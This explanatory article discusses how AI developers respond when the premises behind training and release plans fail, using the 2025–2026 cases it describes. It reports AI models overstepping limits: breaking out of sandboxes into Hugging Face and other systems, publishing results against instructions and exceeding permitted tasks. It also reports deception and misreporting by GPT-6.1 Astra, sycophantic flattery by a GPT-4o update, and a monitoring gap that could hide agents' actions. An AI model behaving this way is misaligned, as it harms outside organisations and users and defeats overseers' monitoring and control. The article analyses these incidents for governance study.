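# Whether to keep an AI development or deployment plan after its premises are undermined

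## Committed plans and the premises they rest on

AI developers plan the training and release of their systems months ahead, and many publish rules about when they will pause. When a developer learns that something a plan relied on is false or doubtful, it has to decide whether to carry on, pause, change the plan or drop it. Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks and has already told customers the date and rented the computers. The model is so good at finding security flaws that the company would not sell it without a filter, a smaller program that blocks requests that look like preparation for an attack. Now the testing team reports a result that casts doubt on the filter, though nobody has shown that the model will do harm. What the company should do depends on what it assumed when it set the date and how the test result affects that assumption.

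### Plans, forecasts, goals and promises

A committed plan is a course of action that an organisation has settled on and begun to act on, so that changing it has a cost. Here the company would have to disappoint customers and leave rented computers idle. (Money that is gone whatever the company does next is a sunk cost, which is a separate matter.)

A forecast is easier to revise than a plan. An analyst who wrongly predicts an October release can write down a new month. The company's plan commits it to a course of action, and engineers, sales staff and customers arrange their work around it, so changing the plan disrupts their work too.

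A goal specifies an outcome but not how to reach it. For example, OpenAI would like to have safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) for its training runs. It calls them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). If they prove harder to write than OpenAI expects, it has no scheduled action to cancel.

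A company can revise a plan when its own reasons change, but a promise gives other people a claim that they keep even then. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match a rival's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the pledge. If he is right, OpenAI could fully carry out its plan for the assessments and still not keep its promise.

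Some commitments are both plans and promises. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as both an internal operating procedure and a public commitment. Companies may also make a promise as a precommitment, to restrict their own later choices.

### Training, deployment and safety frameworks

In a training run, a developer's computers spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. The run usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, the model attempts tasks such as writing a working program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model often runs code and operates other software during RL, so it may be able to affect outside computers long before it is released.

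OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into three stages. In research, staff train and test it inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that tests just before release do nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. A decision to start a training run therefore rests on its own safety premises, whatever the company later decides about release.

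Developers set out many of their rules in a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or pause. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to strengthen protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

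OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed, and also during development for a Critical model. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems if it has the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step.

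METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the policies' shared features, but how firmly they bind companies is open to dispute. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. This is a real gap, because staff will struggle to agree on when assurance has fallen too low if the company has never stated how much it needs.

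### What makes an assumption a premise

A premise is an assumption that, if false, would remove or weaken the organisation's reason for adopting the plan. In the example, the company's belief in the filter is a premise, because the company would not have set the date without it. The company may also assume that its launch event will draw a crowd, but that assumption is not a premise, because the company would have the same reason to release the model if nobody came.

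A plan can rest on a premise that nobody has written down or even noticed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before the summer of 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left some runs in which models used tools unmonitored. That practice made sense only if the unmonitored runs were safe enough.

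The words "or weaken" matter because a plan can be justified on more than one ground. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model if the model was well below the capability thresholds, or if the model had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Evidence of unexpected ability would remove the first ground but leave the second. The second ground still relied on an assumption about ability, because Anthropic also had to confirm that the model was well short of the next threshold.

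AI plans rest on five kinds of premises. The most basic are about what the model can do. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

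Other premises concern whether safeguards work, and these can be wrong even when a developer has judged a model's abilities correctly. OpenAI had trusted its sandboxes to contain the models it was testing, but concluded from the break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The same incident also counted against a premise about model abilities. Fixing that problem takes better measurement, while fixing the safeguards takes more layers of protection.

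Plans also rest on premises about what rivals will do. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and later acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company added that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer relies on such a premise whether it pauses in the hope that others will take similar care or hurries a release because it expects a competitor to get there first.

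A plan also rests on assumptions about what the product is worth, which safeguards and limits on access can undermine. Safeguards add costs. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads, so a budget that left this out would be too low. Limits on access can reduce revenue. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A sales plan that assumed general release of such a model would have lost that premise even though the model worked as intended.

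The last kind of premise concerns what law and government will do. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that set out how its practices matched emerging requirements in California and the European Union. A company that builds procedures around such rules assumes that they will apply more or less as written. Governments can also act in ways a company did not expect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Any developer that had expected voluntary outside assessments to satisfy state officials would have had to reconsider.

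### Evidence that a premise is false, and evidence that removes its support

New evidence undermines a premise if it shows that the premise is false or removes the grounds for believing it. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction for reasoning in general. He used the term "defeater" for any information that obliges a person to withdraw a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true.

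Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example about swans. Someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, a reliable friend, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has offered no evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident. But Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony, which is no longer a reason to believe that some swans are not white.

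The testing team's news two weeks before the release could be of either sort. The team may have disguised attack requests as homework questions and found that the filter let a third of them through, which rebuts the premise that the filter works. Or it may have discovered that the filter was trained on the same requests used in the original test, so its high score may reflect memorization. That undercuts the premise, but the filter may still be excellent.

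An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the company began 60 per cent confident that the filter was good enough, and that a good filter would pass a fair test 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent. The odds that the filter is good enough start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pass multiplies them by 95/5, or 19, which gives odds of 28.5 and a confidence of about 97 per cent. If the test leaked so badly that any filter would have passed, the pass is no evidence and confidence returns to 60 per cent. If the filter had failed a fair test, the odds would have been divided by 19, and confidence would be about 7 per cent.

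If the company wants 90 per cent before it releases, both 60 and 7 per cent are too low, but only 7 per cent looks like bad news about the filter. At 60 per cent, a manager who wants to keep the release date can truthfully say that nobody has found anything wrong with the filter.

Undercutting evidence is also harder to handle because a company with a release date has to act even if it suspends belief. Pollock imagines a person in a windowless room who hears from two equally reliable people, one saying that it is raining and the other that it is not. The sensible response is to form no belief about the weather. The company can likewise form no belief about its filter, but on the release date it must still either release the model or not. It needs a rule for whether doubt counts for or against release. Anthropic had such a rule for capabilities in 2025. If it could not show that a model was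 sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic expected that this might happen well before any model was demonstrably close to the threshold. Without such a rule, a release tends to go ahead on schedule unless someone stops it.

Undercutting evidence also weakens only beliefs that rested on the flawed source, and an organisation may not know which those are. Scott Sturgeon holds that such evidence defeats a person's belief only if the person also has a belief about what that belief was based on; *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo 2016) rejects this claim. Whoever is right, if a company has no record of why its staff trusted the filter, nobody can say whether the leaked test was their main reason or one of six.

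A defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon turns out to bear a grudge, Herbert's testimony counts again. Likewise, the filter's score counts again if the report of a leak was a mistake. An undercut premise is therefore often worth retesting before anyone abandons the plan, whereas a rebutted premise usually means the filter needs fixing.

### Commitments to proceed and commitments to hold back

The release in the example is a commitment to proceed, meaning to train, deploy or release something. Developers also make commitments to hold back, which oblige them to pause or refrain if a stated condition is met. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a new model in training matched or exceeded one that already needed the stronger security standard, the company would pause training until that standard was in place. It would also withdraw a deployed model if interim measures could not adequately reduce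 the risk. Such commitments have little effect on a developer until the condition is met, so the developer may not examine their premises closely until holding back has become difficult.

Those premises often concern what holding back will achieve given how others behave. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic considered what it might do if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI likewise reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

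Dropping a plan when its premises fail can make a developer more or less cautious, depending on what the plan was. This rule stops a release whose filter does not work, but it also ends a pause that made sense only if rivals were careful too, when they are not. The kind of premise does not determine whether dropping the plan is cautious, since a premise about competitors can also support a release. If a developer is rushing a release to beat a competitor that then delays, dropping the plan is the cautious course. Relaxing is not always a mistake either. A developer that paused because a model might have crossed a threshold can reasonably resume once good tests show that the model is far below it.

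Deciding whether to keep a plan is harder when its premises are in doubt but not disproved, and reasons to doubt rivals are easy to find. Laboratories develop models in secret and announce them on release, as METR notes, so a developer rarely has firm evidence about another's safeguards. The table shows the results when a company applies the same standard of evidence to every plan.

| Commitment and premise | Drop the plan on doubt alone | Drop the plan only on proof |
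|---|---|---|
| To proceed: "the filter works" | The release stops | The release goes ahead behind an unproven filter |
| To hold back: "rivals are taking similar care" | The pause ends on a suspicion | The pause lasts until evidence shows otherwise |

Either standard gives one result that a cautious developer would reject. The 2025 policies partly avoided this by requiring different evidence for different decisions. Anthropic required stronger safeguards if it could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI said that before loosening its own requirements it would "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's footnote about rivals included no such standard of proof.

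A developer that treats the two commitments differently may keep holding back for months after rivals have stopped being careful, and fall behind them without making the world much safer. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm a mistaken release would do compared with a mistaken pause.

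## What AI developers did when their safety premises failed

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta learned that safety premises behind their plans to train, test or release models were false or doubtful. Anthropic and Meta had one case each, and the rest were at OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI cases comes from the company's own posts. In several of the 2026 cases containment failed, meaning that a model acted outside the limits its developer had set.

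### A ChatGPT update that some testers doubted

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when that did them no good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

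The plan rested on the premise that OpenAI's tests would expose a badly behaved model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of automated behaviour tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the update to a small share of users while the rest kept the old version, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who chat with each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

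The update had scored well, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test scores were weaker evidence than they looked. Such tests show whether people like a model, and people often like flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same sort of rating to judge its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win a thumbs-up would therefore do well even if its advice was bad. The testers' remarks weakened the scores as evidence by giving OpenAI a reason to ask whether its tests could detect whatever its staff had sensed, though the remarks themselves were little evidence that the model was bad.

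OpenAI had no quick way to answer that question. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company could have delayed the update while it wrote such a test. The delay would probably have caused few problems, since the existing version worked and few people outside the company were expecting a new one.

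By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, three days after the roll-out ended, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was about as easy to reverse as a deployment can be, because it ran on OpenAI's own computers and the old version was still available, but OpenAI could not take back the advice that people had already received.

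OpenAI did not quantify the cost, but it did change the conditions for later launches. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a release, and OpenAI committed to acting on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery. OpenAI is the only source for the testers' doubts and the A/B results, although a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored.

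### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how often the same distance can recur among points on a plane. OpenAI had built the model to work for very long periods without help. The company planned to give staff limited, monitored access and assumed that its existing tests would have caught any serious misbehaviour beforehand.

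That premise failed once people began using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had also relied on many controls that judged one action at a time. That premise failed too, because over hours or days a model could take a series of acceptable-looking steps towards a result nobody would have approved.

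OpenAI paused internal access. It then turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews entire sessions and can interrupt them. Before restoring access, it tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It concluded that limited access could resume, although replaying known failures gives little evidence about how the safeguards would handle new ones.

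The post does not give the number of failures or the date of the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how long staff went without the model. It says only that access returned "several weeks ago" and that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since. The only drawback it mentions is interruption. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been tuning them to block legitimate work less often.

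Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, but outsiders can check one incident. OpenAI had told the model to report a result only on the company's internal chat, but the model published it on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so a developer should begin with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. The case partly supports this, because limited use revealed faults that the tests had missed. But the public post is a reason for caution. Learning from limited use is safe only if two further premises hold, that the mistakes stay small and that somebody notices them in time.

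### The Hugging Face break-in

Both of those premises failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and, according to Fortune (2026), those of four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI had started RL training for several new research models that it did not intend to release, and one of these drove the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, was also involved. OpenAI had kept internet access off in many of the training environments and was relying on that isolation.

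Once OpenAI knew, it stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could restart. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened the isolation of its systems and monitored more of them. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI deactivated the research model altogether.

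OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The only figure it gave was a monitoring overhead of roughly 20 per cent.

Under one of the new measures, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Uncertainty is now a reason to pause, at least for a single run. Before July, much of this work had no monitor.

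The break-in had victims outside OpenAI, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on the company's word. But OpenAI is the only source for how long the pause lasted, what stopped and why each workload was allowed to restart.

### Astra and the rule to halt development

While OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in, it was preparing to release another model, Astra, which had played no part in it. OpenAI had assumed that Astra's cyber capabilities, like those of earlier models, were no more than High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

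When a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

What OpenAI did in August is fairly clear from its own posts.

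| Date (2026) | OpenAI's finding on Astra | Work on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses activities that fall short of new security controls; the rest go on |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Some training and evaluations go on; many workloads are still paused, and so is the largest RL run |
| 28 August | No new announcement | The largest run restarts |
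| 1 September | Astra is Critical | OpenAI prepares the release; some small experimental runs are still on hold |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Whether it broke its rule depends on when the rule began to apply and what ended the halt.

A defender of OpenAI can point out that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that OpenAI did not announce that finding until 1 September, when the stronger controls were already in place. Under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards when a model merely looks likely to cross a threshold, and it did. The defender can add that the framework requires safeguards for Critical models "during development", which would make no sense if development of such models could never continue. In practical terms, OpenAI also needed to run Astra to find out how capable it was and whether the safeguards worked, and it moved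 safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The case against OpenAI starts with the word "specified", because in its 7 August post the company listed kinds of control, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights, without saying how well any of them had to work. On 18 August OpenAI was requiring its "strictest level" of security for work on Astra, but in its three posts from August and 1 September it did not name a Critical standard or say when it had adopted one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting its framework on 18 August, so the expected update had not arrived either. On 28 August OpenAI restarted one of the runs meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

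On balance, OpenAI kept to the rule only on a generous reading, in which the controls it listed on 7 August were themselves the Critical standard. On that reading, the halt ended as soon as it began. In its ordinary sense, "halt further development" implies at least a short gap between the finding and any further work, and OpenAI's posts do not describe one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework's word is "halt".

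This doesn't show that OpenAI acted recklessly. It paused a good deal of work because of doubts, more than three weeks before it was sure, and a total stop might have delayed the safety testing too. But OpenAI's own people decided that Astra might be Critical, that the controls were good enough and that the largest run could restart. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee.

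The evidence for releasing Astra also came largely from OpenAI's own tests. In one, Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the test material had been in the model's training data, which could make the score worthless. The company built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI no longer needed to rely on the suspect score.

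In tests of the safeguards, testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to deal with the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse. Another test, modelled on the July break-in, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none, which is encouraging because this kind of behaviour caused the July incident.

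OpenAI then released Astra on narrower terms. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company warned that the new checks might slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

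OpenAI restarted its largest run on the premise that its new environments would contain its models. Within a month, another research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that model's training run. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it also paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The pause began around 20 September, 23 days after the large run had restarted. OpenAI stopped much more of its work than it had after the July failure, which had gone unnoticed for a week.

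OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it first had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found flaws in both outside software and its own services. The company said it repaired these flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models, and barred the models from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes the new environments as offline.

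OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take more effort to exploit, or one that would set off an alarm. The company published its account on 23 October, three weeks after the work had restarted, so outsiders had no chance to question the terms of the restart beforehand.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that assesses AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The review confirms that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production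 safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, which it had planned to release in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The plan assumed that the model would behave well enough to meet the company's bar for release, but internal tests showed otherwise. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

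The same model had also improved at working through a task without stopping early. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. If so, the fault came partly from the persistence OpenAI wanted, and the company could not simply remove it before October. That helps explain why OpenAI dropped the release instead of postponing it by a week or two.

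Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems and use RL to reward better behaviour. Training could therefore restart after a set of repairs and a round of attacks on the new defences, but GPT-6.1 Astra itself had no restart date. The test results that led to its cancellation come from OpenAI, and the press accounts give no scores. But OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, and it would have had little reason to do that if it did not believe the fault was real.

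### Anthropic, Meta and the case for a wider slowdown

Anthropic planned to measure how well its Claude models could hack, using tests it believed were sealed off from real systems. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the premise had been false for months before the public heard of it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Those dates and the extent of the halt are Anthropic's own account.

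In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. It blamed a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which Rep. Lieu's office posted. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

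OpenAI took the opposite view. Engadget quotes a report in which the company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

The two companies disagree about which premise failed. If each incident came from a local mistake, such as a badly configured test, each developer can fix its own mistake and delay its own model, as Meta did. If the methods all developers use can't yet control models this capable, one company's delay leaves the same danger at the others. Meta's account of its incident fits the first explanation. But three developers reported failures of the same general kind within a few weeks, and OpenAI had another after spending much of the summer on repairs, so local mistakes are a less convincing explanation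 for all of them. Zuckerberg's example shows only that a developer can act alone, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Continue, narrow, pause or cancel

A developer whose safety premise is in trouble can respond in four ways.

| Response | What happens to the plan | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It goes ahead unchanged | OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts |
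| Narrow | Part of it goes ahead, or all of it under tighter limits | OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| Pause | It stops, and the developer means to restart it | OpenAI stops RL training for two weeks after the July break-in; Anthropic halts some RL environments for several weeks |
| Cancel | The developer gives it up | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, deactivates a research model and drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

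A company can choose all four at once for different parts of its work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had deactivated one model, was holding back its largest training run, was allowing work on Astra only under stricter security, and was continuing smaller runs. Headlines called this a pause, which was true of the largest run but could wrongly suggest that OpenAI had stopped training models.

Whether OpenAI cancelled its plan or continued with it also depends on how one describes the plan. OpenAI cancelled it if the plan was to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but continued with it and changed the last stage of training if the plan was to turn that base model into a product. A company can choose the first description to look cautious or the second to reassure investors.

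Pausing, narrowing or cancelling a plan requires a decision, but a plan can continue without one. OpenAI decided to launch the GPT-4o update after weighing what its testers had said. In July 2026, however, it continued training for about a week after the Hugging Face break-in because nobody at the company knew about it.

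## Whether past spending is a reason to continue

When a developer learns that a safety premise has failed, someone at the company will probably object that stopping would waste everything already spent. Economics textbooks call this reasoning the sunk cost fallacy, but some philosophers and economists argue that it is often sensible.

### The argument against counting sunk costs

The standard argument is that a choice can affect only the future, so money already spent is the same under every option and cannot favour any of them. A sunk cost is therefore no reason to continue or to stop. Steele (1996) derives this doctrine from opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by taking one action instead of the next best. Only costs that the person can still avoid belong in the decision, and those all lie in the future.

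Suppose a company budgets $100 million for a training run and expects a model worth $110 million. It has spent $80 million when a rival's release cuts the value of the finished model to $30 million. If the company pays the last $20 million, it loses $70 million on the whole project. If it stops, it loses $80 million. Finishing is better by $10 million, which is the remaining benefit minus the remaining cost.

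Let S be the amount already spent, C the remaining cost and B the value of the finished model. The company ends up with B − C − S if it finishes and −S if it stops. The difference is B − C, which does not depend on S. A manager can check this by asking whether the company would pay $20 million to finish the run if someone else had paid for the first part.

A failed safety premise changes B and C. The $80 million already spent does not make a faulty filter work any better. If the company has to spend another $15 million repairing the filter before release, C rises to $35 million and finishing is no longer worthwhile. If it releases the model without the repair, it has to subtract from B the harm it expects the model to do, including harm to outsiders.

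### Experiments on sunk costs

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, they randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought 1982–83 season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the normal price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for the small-discount group and 3.29 for the large-discount group. The groups had no reason to expect different amounts of pleasure from the plays, so on the standard argument they should have gone equally often.

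This is fairly weak evidence. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The gap in the first half was significant only in one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. A $7 discount had hardly more effect than a $2 one.

The effect was much larger for the unfinished-aircraft question. Students imagined running an airline company that could build a plane invisible to radar, just as another firm began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Some students imagined that their own plane was nearly finished, and others that work on it had not started.

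| The student's project | Money still to spend | Students who would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million plane, 90 per cent complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 |
| A $1 million plane, not started | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| A $10 million plane, not started | $10 million | 10 of 60 |

In a follow-up, students who had already invested also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher than the others did, at 41 compared with 34 on a scale of 0 to 100. Taking economics courses made no difference to how students answered a similar question about ski trips.

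But the students with a nearly finished plane had a better bargain than the other groups, because they could get a $10 million plane for $1 million. Arkes and Blumer added the third version in case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, but the remaining cost in that version was ten times higher. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how little it cost to finish the plane. Boehne and Paese (2002) varied past spending and closeness to completion separately, in an imaginary property development. They told participants the expected sale price, so anyone could work out what finishing was worth, and made them explain their decisions. Closeness to completion still influenced participants more than it should have.

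Arkes and Blumer asked a simpler question that avoids this problem. A student buys two identical TV dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, and can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, as economists would expect, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one.

Later research suggests that the sunk cost effect is real but varies with the situation. Nautilus reports that a large consortium of researchers reproduced it along with nine other psychological findings. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants a project's exact chance of success. Those participants still showed the effect, so it does not depend on overestimating that chance. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the results of two. Petrov et al. found no support for an earlier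 claim that people are more likely to honour sunk time when they have help accounting for it as they would for money.

People can also stop investing too soon. Heath (1995) found that people who had set a budget and could track their expenses cut investment even when spending more would have reduced their loss. *Mnemonomics*, by Baliga and Ely, reports an experiment in which participants who had spent more were at first less eager to finish. They became more eager only when the researchers limited what they could remember.

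Students' answers about an imagined airline may not show how companies behave. Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes research in which firms also systematically failed to ignore sunk costs in losing ventures. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* says that most of the convincing cases involve organisations, but suggests that competition and other non-psychological causes explain them.

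Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue partly because they do not want to look wasteful. They also drew on prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that a loss of x hurts by √x. A football fan would get 3 units of pleasure from a game but would have to sit in a blizzard, a loss of 9, which hurts by 3. With a free ticket she has no preference, since 3 − 3 = 0. If she has paid 16 for the ticket, staying at home feels like −√16, or −4, and going feels like 3 − √25, or −2, so she goes. The ticket money is lost either way, but it changes her choice because the blizzard now adds only 1 unit of hurt instead of 3.

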